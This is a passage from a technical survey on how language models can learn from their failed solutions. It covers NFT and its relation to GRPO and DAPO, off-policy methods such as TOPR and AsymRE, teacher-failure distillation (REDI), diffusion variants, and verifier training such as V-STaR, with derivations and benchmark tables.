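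$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For the pencil problem, these are the weights of 1.73 and −0.58 from earlier. The weights of the two correct solutions add up to 3.46 and those of the six failures to −3.46, so they balance.

NFT produces the same balance. Before the first update, R is 1 for every token, so the gradient of the loss gives each correct solution a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of −p/(1 − p), which is −1/3. The two correct solutions therefore balance the six failures. NFT also multiplies each problem's loss by a factor ω. If ω is √((1 − p)/p), or 1.73 here, the weights become 1.73 and −0.58, and the gradient is identical to GRPO's, although NFT is derived without reference to a reward or a baseline. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes other work that also reduces GRPO to an iterated form of filtered supervised training.

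The derivation explains why GRPO subtracts the average reward, but not why it divides by the standard deviation. That division corresponds to the choice of ω, which Chen and colleagues settled by experiment. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removes the division, which corresponds to ω = 1 − p. It also stops dividing each solution's loss by its length. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller in a long failure than in a short one. Without it, wrong answers became much shorter in tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

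With fresh samples, the average NFT update for a problem is the gradient of its success rate times a multiplier that depends on ω. The table lists the multiplier for the three earlier problems.

| Weight ω | Multiplier | 90% success | 25% success | 5% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(1 − p) | 10 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 1 − p (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √((1 − p)/p) (GRPO) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

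The constant weight puts nearly ten times as much emphasis on the easy problem as on the hard one, even though it looks neutral. Chen and colleagues found that it performed worst and that the other two performed about equally well. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the multiplier in the last row and notes that it favours very easy and very hard problems over those of medium difficulty.

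The main NFT runs use ω = 1 − p, so the weights in the pencil example are 0.75 and −0.25. With this choice, the average update is the plain policy gradient, as it is for filtering with fresh samples. Any advantage over filtering must therefore come from the practical limits of training or from how the methods weight problems.

### What changes as samples age

In each round of the NFT experiments, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 512 problems. Training splits these into 16 batches and makes one update per batch. Only the first update is strictly on-policy. By the later updates, the model has changed and R is no longer 1, so NFT and GRPO differ.

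GRPO ignores a correct token once its ratio rises above an upper limit, and a failed token once its ratio falls below a lower one. This clipping keeps the model from moving too far on old samples, but NFT does not clip. The table shows how strongly each method pushes a token's log-probability in the pencil problem, with the GRPO-matching weight, ε = 1, and GRPO limits of 0.8 and 1.28.

| Ratio R | Correct token, GRPO | Correct token, NFT | Failed token, GRPO | Failed token, NFT |
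|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1.2 | 2.08 | 1.73 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.73 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

For correct tokens, NFT behaves like SFT and keeps the same push throughout. For failed tokens that have become more likely, NFT and GRPO behave the same way, because setting ε = 1 removes NFT's extra penalty. For failed tokens that have become less likely, NFT reduces the penalty gradually, while GRPO eventually drops it.

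### Results on mathematics

The toughest comparison for NFT is with DAPO, an improved form of GRPO. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes DAPO's three main changes. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens have more room to gain probability, gives every token in the batch equal weight, and samples extra problems, keeping only those with mixed results. The original paper, *DAPO* (2025), writes this last rule as a constraint that the number of correct samples for each problem is more than zero and less than the total.

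Chen and colleagues built NFT on DAPO's code and kept its equal token weights and its rule for choosing problems. They trained two models on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of math problems with whole-number answers. The table gives average percent accuracy on six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
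| Filtering | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 49.8 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT beat filtering by 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger one. It was half a point ahead of DAPO on one model and 0.7 behind on the other, which is consistent with their shared gradient. The smaller model's training curves, from three or four runs per method, also show NFT and DAPO improving at a similar pace. NFT's lead over GRPO is weaker evidence about the loss, because the GRPO runs did not replace problems whose samples were all correct or all wrong.

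On the larger model, NFT's gain over filtering was greatest on the hardest competition problems. NFT reached 31.5% accuracy on AIME 2025 and filtering reached 19.1%, compared with 88.4% and 86.2% on MATH500. The pattern was less consistent on the smaller model, where filtering did slightly better on AIME 2024 (33.7% against 32.0%).

These comparisons share training data and most settings. However, the filtering runs weighted all problems equally, while NFT weighted each by 1 − p. Chen and colleagues found that giving more weight to hard problems helped, so part of the gap may come from the weights rather than from the use of failed samples. On the larger model, DAPO had a limit of 32,000 tokens, twice that of NFT. The DPO runs used a variant that compares all 16 solutions at once, and added an SFT term because training was unstable without it.

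Chen and colleagues estimate that correct samples supply about 80% of the total gain on the larger model and failures the other 20%. This is consistent with the final averages, where filtering achieved 78% of NFT's improvement on the larger model and 83% on the smaller one. Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more as models grow, but two models are weak evidence for a trend, especially as only the smaller one had specialised in mathematics beforehand. The 80% is what correct samples achieve alone, so the 20% is what failures add to them, not what failures would achieve alone. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a model trained only on its failures matched the single-attempt accuracy of one trained only on its correct samples.

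Using failures also affected entropy, a measure of how varied a model's answers are. On both models, entropy fell during filtering but rose during training with NFT and DAPO. The fall fits the earlier finding that rewarding only correct samples quickly reduces entropy. Chen and colleagues think NFT's extra exploration may explain its advantage, but the curves don't show that higher entropy caused the better scores.

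*ReNCE* (2026) tests another loss that contrasts correct and wrong answers. The loss had the best average score on six mathematics benchmarks, ahead of GRPO and DAPO, but the standard deviation across repeated evaluations was 6.6 to 9.6 points, so a small lead is weak evidence that the loss is better. The NFT results cover only Qwen models and mathematics, so they don't show how well the method works on code or with other model families.

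### Problems with no correct sample

With NFT, the model learns nothing from a problem when every sample fails. The estimated success rate is then zero, so the fraction in the loss equals 1 whatever the model does, and the gradient is zero. With 16 samples per problem, this happens 44% of the time when the true success rate is 5% and 85% of the time when it is 1%.

GRPO has the same weakness. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each problem contributed to an update when the model wrote eight samples at a time. The hardest problems contributed an average of 2.14 times per run and easy ones 5.26 times. When a hard problem did contribute, GRPO's division by the standard deviation made its update about 17% larger, but that doesn't make up for contributing less than half as often.

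Some evidence suggests that these unused failed samples are useful. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) presents LENS, which adjusts the rewards of failed samples based on the model's confidence in its answers, including when every sample for a problem is wrong. With 16 samples per problem, LENS beat GRPO on the MATH test set with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Base, with larger gains on the two hardest levels.

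Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, argue for leaving out problems on which every sample failed, because nothing indicates that the probability taken from the failures will move to better answers. Their method, NOPO, instead addresses tasks where a checker can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right, such as programming problems checked with public tests. Of the programs Qwen3-4B wrote that passed these tests, 24% were wrong on the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 64.5% were wrong on the TACO benchmark.

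NOPO therefore trains only on failures. Its penalty for a failure shrinks as that failure becomes less likely than it was under a reference model, and NOPO multiplies the penalty by the share of the problem's samples that passed the check. At the start of training, each failure has exactly the weight it would have in NFT with ω = 1 − p if NFT counted every passing sample as correct.

Xu and colleagues measured pass@16 on five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics. NOPO averaged 52.9% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% before training. With Qwen3-8B the figures were 52.1%, 48.3% and 44.9%. GRPO beat NOPO only on OlympiadBench with Qwen3-8B. In that case, the model had to check its own solutions for errors and caught only about 9% of the wrong ones, so NOPO had few failures to learn from. Pass@16 favours methods that preserve variety, and these scores don't measure how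 much accuracy on a single try improved.

### Image generators and robots

Several later methods apply the idea to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy image should change. Methods such as GRPO are awkward to use here because calculating the probability of a finished image takes a lot of compute. Supervised training needs only the finished image. It adds noise to the image and teaches the network to predict the velocity that leads back to the original.

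Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, define two implicit predictions on opposite sides of the old model's velocity:

$$v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v^- = v_{\text{old}} - \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

The loss for a sampled image is

$$L = r\,\lVert v^+ - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v \rVert^2$$

where v is the velocity that leads back to the image, and r, between 0 and 1, rates the image against others for the same prompt. For a bad image, training fits v⁻, which moves the new model's own prediction the other way. The language version has the same form, since π⁻_θ equals π_old minus p/(1 − p) times the change from π_old to π_θ, but there the success rate sets the size of the reflection and here β does.

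GenEval tests how well images match detailed prompts. DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score of the image model SD3.5-Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, while FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than FlowGRPO.

Without the term for bad images, the reward collapsed almost immediately. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that negative examples are essential in diffusion models, unlike in language models, where filtering works well. In *DiffusionART*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest a more technical cause. They found that training on only the bad images collapses too. In theory, either set should be enough, because good and bad images should move the model in the same direction.

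Wan and colleagues attribute the collapse to a slight difference between the velocity that the model uses to generate an image and the one that training computes by adding noise to the finished image. Training on good images moves the model towards the second velocity, and training on bad images moves it away, whatever the images contain. Using both cancels much of this error, but not all. The collapse is therefore weak evidence that bad images contain information that good ones lack, and it has no direct bearing on language models.

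The remaining error also makes DiffusionNFT sensitive to its settings. The method generates images with a slowly updated copy of the model, and the right update speed varies by task. When Wan and colleagues used settings that had worked on GenEval to train another image model, FLUX, training became unstable and sometimes collapsed.

Other developers have nevertheless adopted the method. *Lens* (2026) describes a text-to-image model that uses it for reinforcement learning, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts it to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer time interval. For robot control, *π-StepNFT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two implicit predictions at individual steps in generating each action. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this raised the success rate of one model from 57.6% to 92.0% and of another from 77.1% to 94.0%. Both models had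 started from only a few demonstrations.

Kang, Wei and colleagues (2026) brought the idea back to text in *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment*. They train diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, and build the two implicit predictions from the model's log-probabilities for each token. On mathematics and code, their method matched or exceeded the accuracy of methods that estimate the probability of a whole solution, and it needed fewer steps to generate an answer.

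## Learning from stored failures

GRPO and NFT train on each batch of samples for a few updates and then discard it. Reusing the samples would save a lot of computation. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) cite an estimate that sampling used 87% of the energy in the post-training of OLMo 3 32B Think, an open reasoning model. Stored correct solutions are fairly easy to reuse, since a correct solution stays correct regardless of its source. Stored failures are harder to reuse because the model may have stopped making those mistakes or, if another model generated them, may never have made them.

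### A penalty with no limit

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a failure −1, and training keeps reusing a fixed store of samples. If training applies REINFORCE to the store without any correction, it raises

$$J = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y)\log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{failed}} \mu(y)\log \pi(y)$$

where μ(y) is the answer's probability under the model that wrote the samples and π(y) is its probability now. The first sum has a maximum, which the model reaches by giving correct answers in the same proportions as the store. The second part has none. Halving a failure's probability adds 0.69μ(y) to J whether it falls from 0.04 to 0.02 or from 0.0004 to 0.0002, so training can gain without end by driving it toward zero. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, identify this as the reason that naive REINFORCE eventually ruins a model.

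Fresh samples avoid the problem because a failure with a probability of 0.0004 appears only about once in 2,500 samples, while a stored copy appears in every pass through the data.

The penalty on a stored copy doesn't weaken either. Under softmax, each penalty lowers the failed answer's logit by the step size times 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. That factor is 0.96 when p is 0.04 and 0.9996 when p is 0.0004. A reward raises a correct answer's logit by the same formula, but the increases shrink as p grows. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this asymmetry and shows that a repeatedly penalised failure loses probability exponentially. Most of the penalties soon fall on answers the model hardly ever gives, where squeezing does the most damage.

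Training can limit the damage from penalizing failed samples by shrinking each penalty as the model becomes unlikely to generate that sample, or by keeping the total weight of the penalties below that of the rewards.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) makes the penalties fade. Each correct sample has a weight of 1, as in filtering. Each failure has the weight

$$w(y) = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\, 1\right)$$

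which is its current probability divided by its probability at sampling, capped at 1. If a failure had a probability of 0.04 at sampling and now has 0.01, its weight is 0.25. The store contains four times as many copies of it as fresh sampling would produce, and the weight makes up for that. If its probability rises to 0.08 instead, the ratio is 2 and the cap keeps the weight at 1. While the ratio is below 1, the failure contributes −π(y) to the objective in place of −μ(y) log π(y), so eliminating it completely can add no more than 0.04.

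Weighting old data by this ratio is a standard statistical correction called importance sampling. It recovers the true policy gradient on average if it is applied to every sample without a cap. But a whole solution's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, as in NFT, so a few samples with very large ratios can dominate an update. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) points out that the variance typically grows exponentially with length, and considers uncapped whole-solution weights impractical for language models.

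TOPR doesn't use the ratio for correct samples because it would give almost no weight to correct solutions the model has become unlikely to generate, even though the model has the most to learn from them.

Le Roux and colleagues describe several methods as placing different limits on the same ratio, with separate limits for correct and failed samples. The last two columns of the table give the weights of samples whose probability has fallen from 0.04 to 0.01.

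| Method | Limits, correct samples | Limits, failures | Weight if correct | Weight if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Naive REINFORCE | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Any lower limit above zero for failures provably leaves the penalty unlimited. The clipping in PPO and GRPO also stops the penalties, but most samples in an old store soon fall outside the clipping range and have no effect.

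TOPR's objective is highest when the model gives failures zero probability and keeps correct answers in the same relative proportions as in the stored samples. Filtering and NFT have the same target. With unlimited data and a model that could represent any distribution, TOPR and filtering would therefore reach the same result, so any advantage of TOPR has to come from how the model changes during training and how well it generalises to new problems.

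### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The model generated 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem or 32 to each MATH problem, then trained on all of them in a single pass, without new samples. Correct solutions received a reward of 1 and incorrect ones received −1.

On GSM8K, naive REINFORCE improved the model at first and then collapsed. PPO soon stopped improving because most samples had left its clipping range. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. Training with the same method on only the correct samples was stable but also ended substantially below TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy on a single try.

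Some of the gain on GSM8K came from formatting. The checker rejected any solution that lacked the words "The answer is", and of the four methods that used failures, only TOPR greatly reduced the number of such solutions. Penalizing badly formatted answers is a legitimate use of failures, but the resulting gain is weaker evidence that the model learned to reason better.

The choice among the safer weightings mattered less. Ordinary importance sampling performed as well as TOPR in the standard setup, where only about a third of the samples were failures and the software limited the size of each update. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of failures to 60% and loosened that limit, TOPR still improved the model, but importance sampling increased the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%. Truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher peak than TOPR but did worse when correct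 samples had little weight in the data.

### How the baseline changes the mix of data

With fresh samples, subtracting a baseline from the reward has no effect on the average update. With stored samples, it changes the balance between correct and failed data. If rewards are 1 and −1 and the baseline is c, correct samples have a weight of 1 − c and failures −(1 + c), before any tapering. If a share p of the stored samples is correct, their share of the total weight is

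$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}$$

In the pencil problem, a baseline of 0 gives the two correct solutions a total weight of 2 and the six failures a total of −6, for an effective share of 25%. A baseline of −1 changes the totals to 4 and 0, which is filtering. Using the average reward, −0.5, as the baseline gives 3 and −3. With the average as the baseline, the effective share is 50% at any success rate.

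Le Roux and colleagues built two sets of 50,000 GSM8K samples, one with 10% correct solutions and the other with 50%, and varied the baseline to find the best effective share of correct samples. For both sets, TOPR worked best when this share was about 10% to 20%, and accuracy dropped markedly above 50%. The best share on MATH was similar.

One likely reason is that failures come mostly from hard problems. With baseline c, a problem with success rate s has a total weight proportional to 1 + c(1 − 2s). For the three problems with success rates of 90%, 25% and 5%, a baseline of 0.5 puts 18% of the weight on the easiest and 44% on the hardest, compared with 75% and 4% under filtering. The effective share of correct samples across the three is then 18%, within the range that worked best. Failures may therefore help partly by increasing the weight on hard problems, which a filtering method could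 also do by sampling those problems more.

Choosing samples to get the desired share of correct solutions gave slightly higher accuracy than using the baseline to do so. This led to Anna Karenina sampling, named after the novel's opening line about happy families being alike and unhappy ones differing. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions. Training keeps only the first correct one and fills the rest of a 50,000-sample batch with randomly chosen failures. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so at most 15% of the batch is correct.

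Le Roux and colleagues alternated sampling and training over several rounds. On GSM8K, Anna Karenina sampling reached 79.6% accuracy on a single try, compared with 75.4% when they drew the batch uniformly. Both versions used TOPR and failures, so the difference comes from how the samples were chosen. TOPR also improved faster on a mix of correct and incorrect samples than on correct samples alone. Anna Karenina sampling helped less in the early rounds on MATH, because the model solved few problems and discarding correct solutions hurt training.

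### Keeping rewards ahead of penalties

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, don't use probability ratios. Their method, AsymRE, sets the baseline slightly below the average reward, so that correct samples outweigh failures. Its theory explains why the average itself is dangerous. If training uses a store with average reward r̄ and a baseline V, the push on the logit of answer i is

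$$\mu_i\,(r_i - V) - \pi_i\,(\bar r - V)$$

When V is below r̄, the second term pushes an answer's logit down more strongly as the answer becomes more likely, so the probabilities settle. When V equals r̄, this term vanishes and each logit changes at a constant rate, so the answer with the fastest-rising logit ends up with all the probability.

For example, suppose 30% of the stored answers are a correct solution A, 20% are a different correct solution B, and 50% are a wrong answer C. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.5. Training until the probabilities settle gives these results:

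| Baseline | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| 0 (filtering) | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.5 (the average) | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Raising the baseline favours the more common correct solution until B disappears. Losing B does no harm on this problem, but Arnal and colleagues argue that the same loss of variety makes a language model overfit its training problems.

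Arnal and colleagues tested this on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using eight samples per problem and rewards of 1 and −1. The samples came from a copy of the model up to 250 training steps old. Accuracy tended to rise as the baseline approached the average from below and collapsed once the baseline reached it. With the Llama model, all seven runs that used the exact average collapsed, while a baseline 0.1 lower made training more stable. In the pencil problem, lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the total weights from 3 and −3 to 3.2 and −2.4. AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though they say this comparison needs more testing.

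*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently tested a version of AsymRE and found a less consistent benefit. In one off-policy setting, the method raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy from 46.4% to 48.5%, but the gains were uneven across benchmarks.

Lowering the baseline by δ is equivalent to adding δ times the SFT gradient on every stored sample, including failures. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore interprets AsymRE as REINFORCE plus imitation of the older model. Cao and colleagues show that, when training also has a KL penalty, this imitation keeps the model from favoring answers that the stored samples barely cover. Their guarantee then requires the samples to cover the answers of only one good policy, whereas without the lower baseline they would have to cover those of every policy the model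 could learn.

AsymRE recommends a baseline just below the average, which seems to contradict the TOPR experiments. That baseline puts the effective share of correct samples slightly above 50%, while TOPR worked best at 10% to 20%. The difference probably arises because TOPR's penalties shrink as the failures become unlikely, so training can start with heavy ones, whereas AsymRE's penalties keep their full weight until the model generates new samples.

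Huo and colleagues compared the two approaches on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Their method, DRPO, keeps the full penalty on a failure while it is still fairly likely, then shrinks the penalty exponentially once the failure becomes less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a fixed store and measured pass@8. DRPO reached 15.7%, AsymRE and a variant of TOPR both reached 14.4%, and DPO reached 8.5%. Training on correct answers alone reached 14.0% in a separate set of tuning runs, so even the best method that used failures gained less than two percentage points. A program generated the store, so the stored failures were not necessarily mistakes the model would make.

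### Failures from a teacher

Developers often train a small model on a stronger model's solutions, a process called distillation, and usually discard the wrong ones. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses these wrong solutions in a method called Reinforcement Distillation (REDI). This is not self-training, because the failures come from a teacher, but it poses the same problem of training a student on a fixed set of samples that it did not write.

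The solutions came from an open dataset of DeepSeek-R1's output, and the student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In the first stage, the student trains on 78,000 correct solutions with ordinary SFT. In the second, it makes one pass through 53,000 pairs of a correct solution y_w and a wrong one y_l, with the loss

$$L = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

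where |y| is a solution's length in tokens. With α = 0 this is SFT, and with α = 1 rewards and penalties have equal weight. Xu and colleagues chose 0.8. At a high learning rate, equal weights made the student improve quickly and then collapse, with both correct and wrong solutions losing probability. With α = 0.8 and the same learning rate, it improved as quickly and did not collapse. Smaller values of α lowered peak accuracy.

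The penalty in this loss still has no lower limit. The lower weight, the SFT stage and the single pass kept it under control in these runs, but they don't guarantee stability in longer training.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The average covers five benchmarks, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 3 passes | 76.7 | 18.1 | 41.9 |
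| Then DPO | 81.3 | 24.6 | 47.2 |
| Then SimPO | 81.1 | 24.8 | 47.2 |
| Then equal weights (α = 1) | 81.7 | 25.8 | 47.7 |
| Then REDI (α = 0.8) | 81.7 | 27.3 | 48.3 |
| SFT, 5 passes | 80.4 | 21.9 | 45.8 |
| Then REDI (α = 0.8) | 83.1 | 28.1 | 49.5 |

REDI scores 6.4 points higher than three passes of SFT, but two more passes on correct solutions alone add 3.9 points. A fairer estimate of the benefit from failed samples is the 3.7 points REDI adds after five passes, when SFT was levelling off, though this also includes another round of training on correct solutions. REDI beats DPO by about one point and equal weights by only 0.6, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 on each average. The choice of loss therefore mattered less than using the pairs at all, as long as training didn't collapse.

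The final model slightly outperformed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged 48.6% after training on 800,000 examples. Its solutions also stayed varied. Pass@16 rose from 56.7% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, though it fell from 95.6% to 95.0% on MATH-500.

Tiwari and colleagues reuse samples that a teacher model generated during its own reinforcement learning. One of their teachers, Qwen3-4B-Base, produced about 240,000 solutions while training on 12,000 MATH problems with GRPO. Many came from early in training, when the teacher was weaker. They then trained five student models with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters using the stored solutions. They compared this with ordinary distillation, in which the finished teacher generates new solutions and the student trains on the correct ones.

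Fine-tuning on random correct solutions from the store scored 1.95 points below ordinary distillation, averaged over the mathematics experiments, which included a second teacher. DPO on random pairs helped some students but barely changed the performance of the weakest, Gemma-2-2B. The students that did badly under DPO were those that initially assigned the lowest probability to the correct solutions.

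The recipe that worked starts with SFT on problems the teacher always solved, then applies DPO to problems it solved only sometimes. For each DPO problem, the recipe pairs the teacher's most likely correct solution with its most likely failure. These also tended to be likely under the students, so DPO penalized more plausible text. With this teacher, adding the SFT stage raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 4.3% with DPO alone to 17.1%. Across all students, the recipe scored within 0.37 points of ordinary distillation in mathematics and 0.89 points above it in coding. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small are effectively a tie. For the 4B mathematics teacher, the recipe achieved this without the 58 million tokens of new solutions that ordinary distillation required.

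## Training verifiers on correct and incorrect samples

The methods so far use failures to change what a model writes. Failures can also train a verifier, a separate model that scores solutions. The model that writes the solutions, called the generator, then produces several for a new problem, and the verifier picks one. This is useful when there is no known answer to check the solutions against.

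Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, needs no verifier, but it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. In the pencil problem, three of the eight solutions give the answer 3 and two give the correct answer, 9, so voting returns 3. A verifier that could detect the missing subtraction would choose 9.

A verifier needs to train on incorrect solutions as well as correct ones, whereas a generator can learn from correct ones alone. A generator's probabilities sum to one, so making some solutions more likely makes others less likely. A verifier's scores don't have to sum to one, so if all its training examples are correct, it can minimize its training loss by giving every solution a score of 1, without learning to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

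### Predicting the checker's label

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard recipe, along with GSM8K, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K's human-written solutions and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, almost 750,000 in total. A checker labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and a second GPT-3 model, the verifier, learned to predict the labels. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose the one with the highest score.

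The generator made only two passes through its training data. With more passes, its samples became less varied, and fewer problems had at least one correct solution in 100 tries.

The verifier gives a score after every token. If v is the score and z is the label, 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a failure, the loss at each token is

$$(v - z)^2$$

Averaged over many samples, this loss is lowest when v equals the fraction of solutions with the same opening that are correct. This fraction is the step value, which other methods estimate by sampling continuations. The verifier learns it from ordinary labelled solutions, but has to generalise across openings with different wording.

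Verifiers trained to score every token learned more slowly at first but gave better final results than those trained to score only the complete solution, which soon overfit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, removed most of this difference.

On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to making the model 30 times larger, though the smaller model wrote 100 solutions per problem. With little training data, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised the correct answers to the training problems.

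A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers may often rely on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

### Adding a verifier to the self-training loop

Those verifiers learned from the mistakes of one fixed generator, while V-STaR (Hosseini et al.) collects mistakes from a generator that improves over several rounds. It keeps a growing dataset for the generator and another for the verifier, and both start with the human-written solutions.

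1. The generator writes 16 solutions to each training problem, and a checker labels them.
2. The correct solutions go into the generator's dataset. All the solutions, with their labels, go into the verifier's.
3. The original pretrained model trains on the enlarged generator dataset and becomes the generator for the next round.
4. After the last round, the verifier trains with DPO on pairs of correct and failed solutions from its dataset.

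The two correct pencil samples would go into the generator's dataset, and all eight samples would go into the verifier's. Adding a human-written solution would make three correct solutions to pair with the six incorrect ones, giving 3 × 6 = 18 possible pairs.

The verifier starts as a copy of the model fine-tuned on the human-written solutions, and that fine-tuned model also serves as the DPO reference model. At test time, the verifier scores a solution by the probability it assigns to the text, so it needs no extra output for scores.

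The natural measure of a verifier is best-of-k, the accuracy when it picks one of k samples. Estimating this from a few random draws is noisy. Hosseini and colleagues instead take N solutions to a problem, sort them from highest to lowest score, and calculate the average over every possible group of k:

$$\text{Best-of-}k = \sum_{r=1}^{N-k+1} z_r\, \frac{\binom{N-r}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Here zᵣ is 1 if the solution at rank r is correct, and 0 otherwise. The verifier picks that solution only when the other k − 1 members of the group rank below it. The numerator counts the ways to choose those members from the N − r lower-ranked solutions, and the denominator counts all possible groups of k. The formula assumes that no two scores are equal.

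Suppose the verifier ranks four solutions and, from top to bottom, they are right, wrong, right and wrong. For k = 2 there are six possible pairs. The top solution wins three of them, the next wins two and the third wins one, so

$$\text{Best-of-}2 = \frac{3 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1}{6} = \frac{4}{6}$$

Five of the six pairs contain a correct solution, so pass@2 is 5/6. The verifier falls short of this only because it scores the wrong solution higher in the pair made up of the middle two. A random choice from each pair would be right half the time.

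### What V-STaR gained

Hosseini and colleagues ran three rounds with LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and also tested them on 150 of the easiest MATH problems and on HumanEval. Best-of-64 accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in code than with the earlier methods of filtering and of training a verifier on samples from the initial fine-tuned generator.

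Part of the lead over filtering comes from extra attempts, since the filtered model answered once and V-STaR chose from 64 solutions. In a fairer test of the repeated rounds, three rounds of 16 samples per problem did better than a single round of 48 that also trained a verifier. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to better training data, because a stronger generator makes mistakes that are harder to spot. A fourth round on MBPP added only 0.3 points. Accuracy improved more from one verifier to the next than from one generator to the next.

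DPO also trained a better verifier than the older method of predicting labels. On GSM8K, a label-predicting verifier trained on the same data could not effectively use more than four candidates. Both methods trained only small add-on weights, which may have favoured DPO. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) later outperformed both methods with verifiers that can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Using these verifiers to choose among several solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%.

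The DPO verifier was a poor generator. Within 2,000 updates it became much better at choosing solutions, but its ability to solve problems started to decline after only a few updates. Likelihood displacement is a plausible explanation, since it can make correct solutions less likely while still ranking them above incorrect ones, and a verifier only has to rank solutions. V-STaR avoids this problem by using separate models to generate and verify solutions.

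Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier during training. In each round on MBPP, the generator wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the verifier selected up to eight of the correct ones to keep. After three rounds, best-of-64 accuracy was 53.2% and single-try accuracy was 46.34%, but neither was a substantial improvement over the simpler procedure. The checker had already removed the failures, so the verifier could only choose among solutions that were mostly sound.

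### Scoring individual steps

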